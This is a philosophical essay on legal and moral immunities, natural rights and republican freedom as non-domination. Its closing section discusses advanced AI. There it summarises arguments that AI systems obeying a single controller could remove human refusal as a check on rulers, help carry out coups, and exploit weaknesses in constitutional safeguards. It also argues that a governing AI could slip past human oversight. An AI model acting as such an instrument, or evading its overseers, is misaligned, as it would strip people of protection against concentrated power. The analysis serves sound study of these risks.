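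Taney's opinion contains an example of a nominal position that became genuine. English law had long forbidden imprisonment without lawful cause. But in the 1620s judges held office at the king's pleasure, and when Charles I had the lawyer and scholar John Selden and others locked up on a vague charge of sedition, the judges delayed for two terms. They then offered bail, but with a condition about good behaviour that kept the prisoners in prison. Taney quotes the historian Henry Hallam, who wrote that the Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 gave the English no new right. The Act compelled judges to act promptly on the right they already had. A later statute ended the judges' dependence on the king's pleasure.

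Kramer's test also applies to immunities, with one change. Officials enforce a claim by making somebody comply, but they uphold an immunity by treating a purported change as void and dealing with its consequences. On this version, a legal immunity is genuine if officials can generally be relied on to do that, and one successful act of interference does not make it nominal. If the seller's armed friends hold the field for a week before the police arrive, the buyer is immune throughout, because everyone in the legal system treats him as the owner.

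Merryman's case is harder because the officials were divided. Chief Justice Taney treated the suspension as void, while the president, the attorney general and the army, which held Merryman, treated it as valid. Even if Taney had read the Constitution correctly, his rule seems to have given people in military custody in 1861 little more than a nominal immunity against the president. The courts regained some authority after the war, when the Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that a military commission had no power to try an Indiana civilian while the ordinary courts were open, and Milligan went free.

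Even if an immunity ceases to be genuine when officials ignore it, the first officials to do so cannot use that as an excuse. They depart from the rule while other officials still follow it, so they break a rule that is in force. Only officials who act after the practice has changed can say that there was no immunity left to ignore. This fits Hart's view that the ultimate rules of a legal system depend on what its officials accept.

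### When the state must enforce rights against itself

A government has good reasons to protect the buyer of a field from the seller. It loses nothing by returning the land to the buyer, and it benefits when people are willing to buy and farm. When the government itself has taken the field, its own officials must make it give up something it wants. Similarly, the marshal at the gate of Fort McHenry worked for the same executive branch as the general inside. The American law professor Daryl Levinson, in *Law for Leviathan* (2024), compares constitutional law with international law because both are supposed to bind states and neither has a superior enforcer to make them comply.

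The argument explains why a state has little direct incentive to enforce rights against itself, but it does not show that states never do. Levinson looks for the political reasons they comply. Suppose a government could keep a wrongly seized farm worth £200,000 by ignoring a court. If alarmed lenders then charged it an extra 0.1 per cent a year on £1 billion of debt, keeping the farm would cost it £1 million a year in interest. Politicians who expect to lose an election may also want courts that can restrain the winners. A minister who needs ten thousand civil servants to carry out an order has to worry about how many will refuse.

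These reasons can make a legal immunity against the state genuine, but they depend on what the government needs from other people. A government would have no reason to please lenders if it did not have to borrow, and it would not have to worry about refusals if it could rely on whoever carried out its orders, whether soldiers or AI systems.

### Liberties that were never the ruler's to grant

Defenders of natural rights hold that some liberties exist without the government's cooperation. Henry IV declared the Edict of Nantes perpetual and irrevocable, but French law let Louis XIV revoke it. Louis's edict of 1685 banned Protestant worship and gave ministers two weeks to convert or leave the country. A believer in natural rights would say that Henry had only recognised a liberty that Protestants already had, so Louis could not take it away.

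Henry's promise alone would not support this conclusion. It might give Protestants a moral claim that the crown keep its word, but, like the racecourse company's promise, it would leave the power to revoke in place. A moral immunity needs a different argument, and John Locke supplied one in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). It is directed at arbitrary power over people's lives, liberty and possessions, and runs roughly as follows:

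1. Nobody can transfer to another person more power than he has himself.
2. Nobody has arbitrary moral power over his own life or over the life, liberty or possessions of anyone else.
3. A government's moral power consists only of what its subjects have transferred to it.
4. So no government has arbitrary moral power over its subjects.

In Hohfeld's terms, Locke derives the subjects' immunity from their own disability. Rulers lack any power that their subjects cannot give them. For the same reason, Locke thought that a man could not make himself a slave by agreement.

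Locke supported the second premise by arguing that people are God's workmanship and belong to God. Someone who does not believe this may think that adults can choose to give up nearly any liberty to a king. But the king would still have to show that they had done so. No Protestant born in France in 1650 had agreed that the king could end his liberty to worship, so if the third premise is true, Louis lacked that power whether or not people belong to God. The third premise is more doubtful, because many philosophers think that a government can have authority by keeping the peace or treating people fairly, even if nobody transferred anything to it. They would need another reason why this authority does not extend to worship, but many such reasons are available.

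Even if Locke's argument succeeds, it covers rather few of the liberties people receive from others. A man has no natural liberty to walk across somebody else's field, and a town has none to hold a market under royal protection. Such liberties are usually the grantor's to give, and the grantor may keep a moral power to revoke them.

Jeremy Bentham thought natural rights were nonsense. In *Anarchical Fallacies*, written in the 1790s against the French declarations of rights, he argued that rights come from actual laws made by legislators. A good reason for wanting a right is not a right, just as "hunger is not bread". He also thought the idea was dangerous. A sensible critic, he argued, admits that a bad law is a law and proposes to repeal it, while a believer in natural rights denies that it is a law and calls on everyone to resist. He also thought that no government could function if natural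 liberties could never be limited, because every law limits somebody's liberty.

Bentham was right that hungry people need bread, and a moral theory could not protect a Protestant from the king's troops, but this does not show that the theory is false. Bentham himself condemned laws for failing to promote happiness, a standard no legislature had enacted. If a moral standard can apply to legislators without being law, it is not obvious why morality cannot also limit how their decisions change people's moral duties.

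His second objection fails once legal and moral immunity are separated. A Huguenot (a French Protestant) could agree that the edict of 1685 was valid law in every French court and still maintain that it left his moral liberty to worship intact. Whether he should resist the edict would be a further question. The objection about unlimited liberties succeeds against careless declarations, but a liberty can have limits even if no ruler has the power to end it.

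Bentham could have raised a better objection, which is that there is no official record of moral immunities. When a Missouri judge issued a writ for a prisoner named McDonald, General William Harney first denied having custody of him. According to Oxford University Press, Harney then said he could not in good conscience obey the writ and appealed to "the higher law". McDonald could have appealed to a higher law too. One of them may have been correct, but no one was responsible for finding out, and Harney had soldiers to enforce his own view.

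### Complaint, resistance and blame

A moral immunity changes what its holder can complain about. When the farmer ends a camper's free permission with fair notice, the camper may be disappointed, but she was morally entitled to end it. A Protestant whose church Louis closed could complain that the king had wronged him, even if the king had followed French law exactly. The Protestant could also say that he was still morally free to worship, whereas the majority left Cowell with a grievance but no liberty to stay.

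For that reason, he did not act wrongly merely by disobeying, and neighbours who hid his minister did not help him do wrong. A moral immunity does not justify every kind of resistance. Burning down the governor's house might be disproportionate or bring reprisals on other Protestants. Locke defended resistance to tyranny, but thought that people would put up with a great deal before they tried it.

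Blame extends to the people who carry out the order. A constable who removes the camper can say that the camper no longer had permission to stay. A soldier who breaks up a prayer meeting can say only that the worshippers no longer had legal permission to meet. If their moral liberty survived the edict, he needs some other excuse, such as a well-founded fear that his officers would have him shot. Soldiers who believe that the liberty survived may sometimes refuse to act, and then a moral immunity has some effect on what the ruler is able to do. But the effect comes from the soldiers' belief, which they could hold or lack whether or not it is true.

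A moral immunity does not by itself make anyone less exposed to interference. Locke wrote that a man is much worse off facing the arbitrary power of one person who commands 100,000 men than facing that of 100,000 separate individuals. In the 1680s Louis XIV's officials lodged dragoons in Protestant homes, where they ate the food, broke the furniture and beat their hosts until the family converted. If Locke was right, the king had no moral power to end that family's liberty to worship, but the dragoons could still stay until he recalled them.

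## Whether exposure to revocation makes a person unfree

Suppose a Protestant family in a remote village worshipped every Sunday in the early 1680s and never met Louis XIV's dragoons, because no official had thought of sending them there. If freedom means that nobody interferes with what you do, the family was free to worship. On an older view, which goes back to republican Rome, it was not free, because it could worship only as long as the king chose to let it.

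### The kindly master and the tolerant employer

Roman writers used the word *dominatio* for a master's relation to his slave. A slave with a kindly master might spend his days as he pleased and never be whipped. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive the Roman view, thinks such a slave is still unfree. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares the master to a doorkeeper. Every door may be open, but if the doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes, you get through only because he lets you.

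Pettit calls the freedom that the slave lacks "non-domination". In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free to do something or not to the extent that nobody has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere" in the choice. Interference includes preventing an act, penalising it, threatening a penalty and lying about what the options are. An ability is uncontrolled when nothing would reliably stop its holder from using it if he wanted to. The master's kindness does not control his ability to interfere, because his kindness is only a fact about what he wants at present.

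Slavery is a difficult example to learn from because so many other things are wrong with it. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) also gives a milder example. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but at election time he lets her say what she likes. She has a liberty to speak in Hohfeld's sense, but Pettit denies that she is free to speak, because her speaking depends on her employer's will.

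The employer cannot stop her from speaking, but if he fires her, he replaces the option of speaking and keeping her job with the option of speaking and losing it, which Pettit counts as interference. Pettit would reach the same verdict if the employer were a company, or if the employer wished the law had not given him this power.

A person can depend on a revocable permission and still be free. Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating with others and changing jobs. A person is free if she has enough protection in these choices, and as much as everyone else. His rough test of "enough" is whether she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The man crossing a field by permission can probably pass this test, because he will take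 another path if the owner revokes the permission. The worker may not pass it if she has a family to support and there are few other jobs.

### Wanting less and flattering more

Pettit's argument for going beyond non-interference begins with a mistake he finds in Hobbes, who thought that a person is unfree only if something stops him from doing what he has a will to do. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known modern defender of freedom as non-interference, pointed out that on a view like this, a prisoner who longs to leave could make himself free by learning to enjoy prison. Since the door would still be locked, freedom must depend on all of a person's options, including those he does not want.

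Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further and concluded that a slave cannot free himself by changing his master's wishes, just as a prisoner cannot free himself by changing his own. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes Pettit as saying that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful". Yet if freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave who charmed his master into leaving him alone would be free.

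Pettit's argument needs the two cases to be more alike than they are. The prisoner gains no options by adapting, whereas the slave who succeeds in charming his master does gain some. Berlin could say that the slave has become freer by humiliating himself. He could also explain why the humiliation matters. If the worker can safely speak at election time only by laughing at her employer's jokes all year, her employer has attached a penalty to not laughing, which is already interference.

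So the argument about flattery does not refute Berlin in cases where people need to flatter. The test case is someone who does not need to, such as a slave whose master would leave him alone even if he were rude. The argument does not apply there, so the case against Berlin depends on whether we agree with Pettit that the slave is unfree. Most people do agree, but perhaps for reasons other than Pettit's. The master could die and leave the slave to a cruel son, and the slave probably cannot own anything or sue anyone.

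### Capacity and legal power

A person with a Hohfeldian immunity can still be unfree in Pettit's sense, because the immunity limits only what others have the legal power to do, and domination depends on what they are able to do. The woman who sold her field has no legal power to take it back, but she dominates the buyer if she can return with armed friends and no police will stop her.

The overlap is greater than this case suggests, because revoking a liberty can itself interfere with someone. On Pettit's account, a person replaces an option if he attaches a drawback to it that the chooser cares about. Suppose a camper on a farmer's land would hate to be a trespasser. When the farmer says "I revoke", she replaces his option of camping lawfully with the option of camping unlawfully, so she interferes with him just by speaking. If he does not mind trespassing, her words make him no worse off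 until someone enforces them.

The employer's capacity also depends on a legal power. His letter firing the worker ends her job only because the law gives it that effect. If the law made dismissals for political speech void, he could send the same letter, but she would keep her job and he would still owe her wages. An immunity therefore protects people well against interference that works through a legal act, such as dismissal, eviction or disqualification from voting. It does much less against a beating, because the injury doesn't depend on the law giving the act any effect. To be protected from violence, people need claims that others not hit them, and someone to enforce those claims.

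Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies. Being immune consists in having antibodies in the blood, whether or not the person knows about them, and is not a separate state that the antibodies cause. In the same way, he thinks, good laws make people undominated just by existing and inhibiting the powerful, even if nobody appreciates this. The comparison fits a legal power exactly, because a rule that makes a dismissal void takes away the employer's power to dismiss. It fits physical capacity only if officials enforce the law. A statute against beating servants does not inhibit a master who knows that no magistrate will hear their complaints. Pettit partly allows for this, since he says that laws work better when social norms support them, and that norms can sometimes protect people without the law.

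Henry Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) offers a version of the republican view that is closer to Hohfeld. Richardson ties domination to the purported exercise of a normative power, in which someone claims to change what other people have a duty to do. A king who forbids a family to worship claims this authority over them, while a mugger who takes a wallet need not claim any authority over its owner. Richardson's account captures the king's claim that the family would do wrong by praying, which Pettit's definition can miss.

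But Richardson's account is not an account of immunity, because it includes the word "purported". If the king has no power to end the family's liberty, his edict is void and they are immune against it, but he has still purported to exercise a power over them. So they could have a perfect immunity and still suffer domination in Richardson's sense, especially if their neighbours believed the edict was valid. The account also must be read carefully to cover the kindly master. If he has never given an order, he has not purported to exercise any power, and on this account his slave is unfree only if it is enough that he could give orders at any time.

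### Whether claims are enough

Republicans usually describe non-domination as a kind of protection, without saying which of Hohfeld's relations provides it. In *Non-domination without Rights?*, Pala (2023) argues that claims do, and that they are a necessary part of non-domination, not merely a cause of it in the way a lock might make a house secure. Without claims, a person would lack the authority that an undominated person has and the respect due to her, others would not be accountable to her in the right way, and her protection would not be robust. Layman holds that secure rights are also sufficient for non-domination.

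Claims seem well suited to holding people accountable. If a neighbour locks a gate across the walker's path for no reason, the walker can demand that he open it only if the neighbour owes him a duty not to block the path. An immunity does not create such a duty, so an irrevocable liberty alone would give the walker no grounds for complaint. Authority probably requires both claims and powers. A homeowner can tell a salesman to leave, or invite him in, because he has a duty to stay out and she has the power to waive it.

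Robustness is different, because a claim protects its holder only while it lasts. Suppose the worker has a claim that her employer not punish her for speaking, but he can cancel it by changing the staff handbook. Her protection against him then depends on his own will, since he can cancel the claim and fire her without breaching any duty.

Pala could reply that she needs a further claim, that her employer not change the handbook. This would help, but if the employer can cancel that claim too, it only adds another step, and if he cannot, she has an immunity. The same is true of any claim she adds after that, so at some level she needs an immunity for any of her claims to be robust.

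Claims and immunities therefore serve different functions, and the worker needs both. This amends Pala's argument in only one respect: claims are still a necessary part of non-domination, but they do not make it robust on their own.

The plausibility of Layman's view depends on what makes a right "secure". If a right is secure only when nobody can violate it with impunity or cancel it at will, then secure rights include immunities, and it is much easier to believe that they are sufficient. But a person would still need the right set of them. Pettit argues that people without resources may sign contracts that allow others to dominate them. A man with no savings, in a town with one employer, might agree that the employer may fire him for his opinions. Nobody has violated or cancelled his claims. On Pettit's view, he also needed welfare payments so that he could afford to turn the contract down.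 A defender of Layman could add a right to those payments, though the list of required rights may become long.

### The probability objection

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree with Pettit and think that other people's power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that those people are likely to use it. If a grantor will almost certainly not revoke a liberty, the grantee is almost as free as he would be with an immunity.

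The size of the risk can greatly affect a grantee's chance of keeping a liberty. If a grantor has the same chance *p* of revoking the liberty each year, whatever happened in earlier years, the liberty has a chance of (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup> of lasting 30 years. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, this is about 74 per cent, so roughly one grantee in four will lose the liberty within that time. At 0.1 per cent, it is about 97 per cent.

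An immunity against the grantor does not necessarily make a liberty more likely to last. If the grantor has no power to revoke, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the legislature will abolish the liberty, the grantee again has a 74 per cent chance of keeping it for 30 years. A revocable liberty from a very reliable grantor would last longer on average. Someone who cared only about keeping the liberty should prefer the reliable grantor.

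These figures apply only if the risk does not depend on what the grantee does. Suppose the worker faces a yearly chance of dismissal of 0.1 per cent if she praises her employer's party and 5 per cent if she criticises it. Her chance of keeping her job for 30 years is then 97 per cent if she always praises it and 21 per cent if she always criticises it. A record of her career might show only that she spoke at every election and that nobody punished her.

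Carter and Kramer measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of things she could do, and this employee probably could not criticise the party for 30 years while keeping her job. So they can agree with Pettit that the employer's power makes her less free, and they can say how much less. Their remaining disagreement with him is again about the master who is very unlikely to interfere whatever his slave does.

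Critics have looked for examples of this kind where the republican verdict seems silly. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, discusses one from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. A former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because he enjoyed maintaining them. He had no wish to fire them, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus thought it absurd to say that his freedom increased when the general gave the missiles up.

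Some republicans reply that domination requires a social relationship, which Gaus and the general did not have. Bryan rejects this reply because a person can depend on somebody he has never heard of, and he accepts that the general made people less free. He thinks the example reveals a fault in the world's institutions, which ought to keep track of nuclear weapons. He seems right about the weapons. However, someone could agree that the general should not have had them because even a small chance of a nuclear explosion is very bad, without accepting that the general made anyone less free. To test the claim about freedom, the example needs a harm small enough for the risk to be trivial, and the claim is then harder to believe.

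In his reply, Pettit accepts that probability matters. He and Lovett argue that protection should make interference as unlikely as possible *if* the powerful person turns hostile, but he refuses to count the person's present goodwill as part of that protection. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an employer will want to fire a worker for her opinions this year. Under one law he will succeed if he tries, and under another a tribunal will stop him nine times out of ten. The worker's overall risk is 1 per cent under the first law and 0.1 per cent under the second. On Pettit's account, the figures that matter most are the employer's chances of success if he tries, which are 100 per cent and 10 per cent. If the employer under the first law became kinder, so that his chance of wanting to fire her fell to 0.1 per cent, the overall risks would be equal, but she would still have no protection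 if he changed his mind.

Pettit (2026) distinguishes between what is possible *for* someone and the mere possibility *that* something will happen. It is possible for the employer to fire the worker now, and it is also possible that a stranger will buy the firm next year and acquire the same power. She should worry about the stranger only to the extent that he is likely to buy the firm. Pettit thinks she has two complaints about her present employer, one about the risk that he will fire her and another about being under his power, and that the second remains however small the risk.

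A comparison with natural risks supports him. If a river has a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently washing away the walker's path, he again has a 74 per cent chance of using it for 30 years. But he does not use the path by the river's permission, and he has no reason to try to please it. An owner with a 1 per cent chance of revoking can at any time set conditions for letting him continue. So the two cases differ in a way that the 74 per cent figure does not capture, even if she never sets any.

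This makes Pettit's second complaint intelligible but does not show that it is about freedom. Carter and Kramer could accept that it is bad to live by another person's permission and call it a loss of dignity or equality. The gap between the views may also be smaller than it looks, because Pettit regards domination as a matter of degree. A person's exposure varies with how long another's power lasts, how heavy a penalty he can impose, and how difficult or dangerous it would be for him to use that power. More surprisingly, Pettit says that someone's ability to interfere may vary with how psychologically congenial he finds it. If this meant that a gentle master dominates less than a cruel one, Pettit would be conceding a good deal to Carter and Kramer. He probably means something closer to a disability, since Simpson reports that Pettit elsewhere treats a phobia as a real check on a person's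 will. A master who faints at the sight of blood may be unable to whip anyone, whereas one who merely disapproves of whipping is able to but chooses not to.

### Whether the people would be another master

A state strong enough to restrain employers and masters is strong enough to dominate everybody. Pettit's remedy is for citizens to control it together, through elections, courts, protest and, in the last resort, resistance. Simpson argues that this remedy recreates the problem:

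1. A group dominates a person if its members could interfere with him by acting together and nothing outside their own wills prevents them.
2. The people can control the state only if they are able to act together against it, if necessary by revolution.
3. A people able to do that could also act together against any individual.
4. So each individual lives under the domination of either the state or the people.

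Simpson supports the first premise with a story about three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In one version, one master is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent. The slave plainly depends on those two, since he will suffer if either changes her mind. In another version, all three are benevolent. Two of them would now have to change their minds for the slave to be harmed, but Simpson thinks he still depends on their goodwill and would be wise to keep on good terms with them all.

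Simpson sets the story in a part of rural India where, in living memory, villagers lynched Dalits, people whom the caste system treats as untouchable, for drawing water from a shared well. In his version, every villager has since come to reject caste, and a Dalit now uses the well without fear. If only the villagers' beliefs have changed, his safety depends on those beliefs, just as the slave's depends on his master's kindness. Simpson concludes that non-domination is impossible and that a free society has to rely on civic virtue.

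Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of people who *might* form a group is not yet a group with an ability. Suppose a woman runs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours are strong enough together to overpower her. Two of them would like to, but they cannot do it together unless each knows that the other is willing and they have some plan for where and when to meet. In a healthy society, it is risky to ask neighbours whether they would join an attack, so these two may live next door to each other for years without having the ability to act as a pair.

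By contrast, when a black customer entered a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers could all know that if one of them told him to leave, the others would back her up. They could throw him out whenever they liked, so on Lovett and Pettit's account they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee. Democratic citizens might be organised in this way to resist an abusive government, because they have parties, unions and memories of past protests. That does not mean they are organised to attack a particular person, and the habits that help them resist a government may also make them turn on anyone who suggests such an attack.

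This answers the claim that any crowd dominates everyone near it, but it is less convincing in the case of Simpson's slave. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters could very easily come to an understanding, so the slave may have good reason to fear them and defer to them. They say this is a reason to fear that domination will arise, but that he is not dominated yet. Yet the slave will be just as careful not to annoy the masters as he would be if they had already made a plan. If the dependence that worries Pettit is the kind that makes people flatter and defer, it is odd to make domination depend so heavily on whether the masters have spoken to each other.

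Hohfeld's distinctions suggest a better answer for legal powers, because a power to block a change is different from a power to make one. Suppose a constitution lets voters reject any amendment in a referendum but does not let them propose one. If the government wants to abolish jury trial by amendment, the voters can stop it, but they cannot abolish jury trial themselves or end any particular person's right to it. So a body can have the power to protect an immunity without having the power to remove it, and step 3 fails for legal powers. Step 3 remains plausible for physical force, since a crowd that can storm a palace can also storm an ordinary house.

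Pettit makes a similar point in 2026 about groups that have only ready-made plans. Lifeguards on a beach may have plans for a swimmer with cramp and for one carried out to sea, and they can act together only on those plans. He thinks the constitution likewise gives citizens plans for choosing and challenging governments, but none for persecuting an individual. Drivers who all follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together, but this does not enable them to organise an attack on cyclists.

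The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that the people would not need a new plan, because they could stop checking the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit answers that people who can do something together cannot always stop doing it together, because they may have no plan for stopping. That is true, but a minority can suffer without any plan to abandon it, since each citizen may decide for himself that somebody else's rights are not worth a protest.

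Elections also give a majority a ready-made plan for acting against a minority. In 1953 a mostly white South African electorate returned the government to power while it was trying to remove Coloured voters from the common roll. Pettit would say that a good constitution denies the state any power to discriminate in this way, by requiring general laws and dividing authority between institutions that check each other. But South Africa's courts upheld such a limit only until the government enlarged the Senate. Simpson therefore seems right that institutions need some virtue in the people who run them, though this is far from showing that everyone is always unfree.

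### Inferiority instead of unfreedom

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny gives a different account of what is wrong with the kindly master. He thinks the slave's complaint is about standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On this view, one person can be another's inferior because the other has power over him, has more power than he does over third parties, or has greater status for no good reason. Such inequalities are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if, for example, they are brief, cover only a small part of life, or are easy to escape.

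The tempering view explains the field case well. The owner can revoke the walker's permission, but this gives her no power over him anywhere else, and he can avoid her altogether by staying on the road. The worker with only one possible employer has much more to complain about. Pettit reaches similar verdicts by asking whether a basic liberty is at stake, so these cases give no reason to prefer one view over the other.

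Pettit and Kolodny differ more over goodwill. As Pettit interprets Kolodny, a difference in power makes someone inferior only if it shows up in how the two people act or feel. The stronger person may use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker person may fear it or be grateful that the stronger one does not use it. Pettit's example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that on Kolodny's view, Nora would no longer be Torvald's inferior if he sincerely regretted having this power and never used it, and she refused to be impressed by it, even if the law stayed the same.

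Pettit thinks this leaves too much to Nora that the law should do. If she can end her subordination by becoming defiant, she is partly to blame for it when she is frightened instead. He also rejects Kolodny's suggestion that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to rank. For Pettit, a master is someone with power over others, and people at his mercy will usually mind that more than being beneath him. This is persuasive about Nora, who might reasonably want the law changed however Torvald felt. It is less persuasive against Kolodny's whole theory, because Kolodny supports legal protection for wives and workers and can defend it as the most reliable way to prevent people from becoming inferiors.

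They also disagree about who can put a person in this position. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to say that someone ranks below a collective body such as a company or a state. His view still allows an objection to the officials who make its decisions, because a state without "the robes and badges" is other people. Pettit thinks the state itself can dominate its citizens. This seems an advantage of his account when responsibility is widely spread. If forty officials each make a small part of the decision to end a family's pension, the family may not be the social inferior of any one of them, but the state can still end the pension at will.

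Cass (2023), in *What Is the Point of Nondomination?*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with republicans that goodwill and self-restraint are not enough, and that people need suitable laws. But he argues that protection from domination matters because it gives people equal civic status, and that republicans are mistaken to defend it as a kind of freedom. If he is right, someone could accept everything Carter and Kramer say about freedom and still have a reason to want an immunity against a grantor who will almost certainly never revoke. A worker with a 97 per cent chance of keeping her job for 30 years may not be much less free than a tenured colleague, but she can still object that she needs permission to speak when he has a right to.

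## What immunity against a controller of advanced AI would require

A worker whose freedom to speak depends on her employer's permission may be able to find another employer, or a tribunal that her employer does not run. Under a controller of advanced AI, she might find neither. Such a controller is a person or group obeyed by AI systems that do much of the work of an economy or a state. It could be a president, a chief executive or a small committee, and could have reached this position lawfully.

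Nobody is in this position as of October 2026. The case assumes that AI systems can do most jobs, including policing and soldiering, that institutions have given them those jobs, and that they reliably obey the same person or group. Any of these assumptions could turn out false. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and public administration, a level they thought was far beyond the AI of April 2025. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to use such AI to seize power.

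Immunity against a controller of advanced AI is hard to secure because every legal immunity described so far depended on officials to uphold it, and such a controller might not need officials.

### The loss of human refusal

In general terms, Davidson and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Even a dictator needs other people to fight, administer and produce for him.
2. Those people can refuse, so he has to keep enough of them on his side.
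3. AI systems loyal to one person could do their work.
4. So a ruler who had such systems would no longer need anyone's support.

Davidson and colleagues give several examples of refusal. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order, but after a public outcry Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. They also mention soldiers who refuse to join coups and employees who expose their companies. They add that strikes might achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and that a ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him to power.

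People often obey their rulers, as Louis XIV's dragoons and the soldiers who held Merryman did, but even occasional refusals can obstruct a ruler who needs many people. Suppose an order requires the cooperation of twenty officials, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If twenty copies of one AI system do the same work, they will probably all react in the same way, so a 10 per cent chance of refusal leaves a 90 per cent chance that all twenty obey.

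The figure of 12 per cent is too low for real officials, because they copy each other and a ruler can replace them one at a time. If an AI system refuses unlawful orders 99 per cent of the time, and all its copies refuse together, it will stop such an order more often than the twenty officials would. So automation does not have to weaken this check on rulers, but much depends on which orders the systems refuse and who decides that.

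Davidson and colleagues expect pressure for AI systems that follow the law, particularly in governments and armies, and do not expect systems to be loyal to leaders by default. But they worry that leaders will want loyal systems, that leaders already have legitimate authority to give many kinds of orders, and that a war or emergency could cut short any scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about the law. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which takes priority.

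Human soldiers also have personal reasons to refuse orders. An article in Lawfare discusses a hypothetical president who orders a commando unit to kill a political rival. The unit's members would have a legal duty to refuse, and could go to prison if they obeyed. The article points out that this deterrent would disappear if an AI system took their place, because nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about nuclear weapons, where human disobedience has been a safeguard, and asks whether AI systems in control of weapons could allow for such disobedience.

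### AI and domination

On Pettit's view, people would be unfree even if a controller of advanced AI left them all alone, because they would still depend on the controller's goodwill. Several writers have applied this view to AI.

Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that AI already dominates people. Advertising and social media companies can use algorithms to influence what their users do and believe, including how they vote, and users have few ways to hold them accountable. One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices will not spoil the surprise.

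Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests measuring one party's power over others by its degree (how much it can do to them), its scope (how much of their lives it covers) and its concentration (how many people it extends to). The advertisers' power over the man is small in degree and narrow in scope, although they have the same power over many other people. He can avoid it with a click, so calling him unfree seems an exaggeration. Influence over elections is more serious. A controller of advanced AI would score highly on all three measures, because he could freeze a person's bank account, cut off her electricity and send the police to her door. Lazar also thinks that when people have effective control of an AI system, the power it exercises is theirs.

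Hamilton discusses a more hopeful argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that automated government could reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm has no will, leaves officials less discretion, and does not treat people worse out of hunger or pride. This is plausible for a pensioner whose payments follow a fixed program rather than a clerk's mood. But she gains independence only if nobody who dislikes her can rewrite the program. Sparks and Jayaram accept a similar condition when they say that a bank's lending algorithm must not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A controller's systems would not meet this condition, because they would do little more than transmit the controller's will.

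In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a governing AI system far more capable than any human institution. To make the case as favourable as possible, Rost assumes that the system has a limited mandate and tries to fulfil it, and that people can legally override the system and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost argues that it would still dominate them, however benevolent it was, because a formal right to override a governor does not prevent domination if people lack the practical ability to exercise it.

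According to Rost, several familiar checks depend on overseers being able to judge performance. Even if a central bank is secretive, legislators can question its governor and appoint a different one. Both checks work because legislators, with help from their own economists, can tell whether the bank is doing its job. If they lost that ability, both checks would fail at once, because legislators would not understand the bank's answers or know when to replace anyone.

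A large difference in ability does not always have this effect. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but the patient can still decline the operation. Rost's conclusion therefore also assumes that a vastly more capable system could get around whatever limits people placed on it. Rost allows that sufficiently strong structural constraints might be an answer, and that several systems checking each other would change the analysis.

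The argument applies only in part to a human controller, whose motives people can understand without superhuman intelligence. They can see, for example, why he would close a newspaper that had insulted him. But his critics might have to investigate him with much weaker AI than his, or with systems he runs, and then their checks could also fail together.

### Six requirements

Suppose a controller grants an editor the liberty to publish a newspaper that criticises him, and declares that he will never be able to take this liberty away. His AI systems run the police, the banks and the printing works. For her to have an immunity that she can rely on, six things seem necessary:

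1. a rule under which the controller has no power to end her liberty;
2. no power on his part to change that rule;
3. a judge whom he neither appoints nor runs;
4. people or AI systems that treat his forbidden orders as void;
5. no capacity on his part to replace or retrain them; and
6. a way for her to learn of a breach.

This list is inferred from Hohfeld's scheme and the cases about racegoers, colonies and prisoners. None of the writers on AI proposes it, and it may be incomplete.

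If no rule denies the controller the power to revoke the editor's liberty to publish, she is in Cowell's position. Once the controller revokes it, his police can lawfully seize her next issue, even if revoking it broke a promise.

A rule that the controller can change gives her only a temporary immunity. He could also change it indirectly, by persuading or pressing the people who have the power to change it. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to be good at finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that countries or companies with a temporary lead could use that lead to shape regulation in their own favour. A six-month waiting period should hold up better than a two-thirds vote requirement, because it lasts six months however clever the controller's systems are, while the vote requirement protects her only if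 he cannot win over or replace enough of the voters.

The editor also needs someone other than the controller to decide what the rule means. South Africa's government spent several years overcoming the judges who protected Coloured voters. If the judges were AI systems on the controller's computers, he might be able to change their view of the law in an afternoon. Human judges would be slower to change, but they could still depend on him for the facts. A court that gets all its police records from his systems may sincerely but wrongly rule that the editor broke the law.

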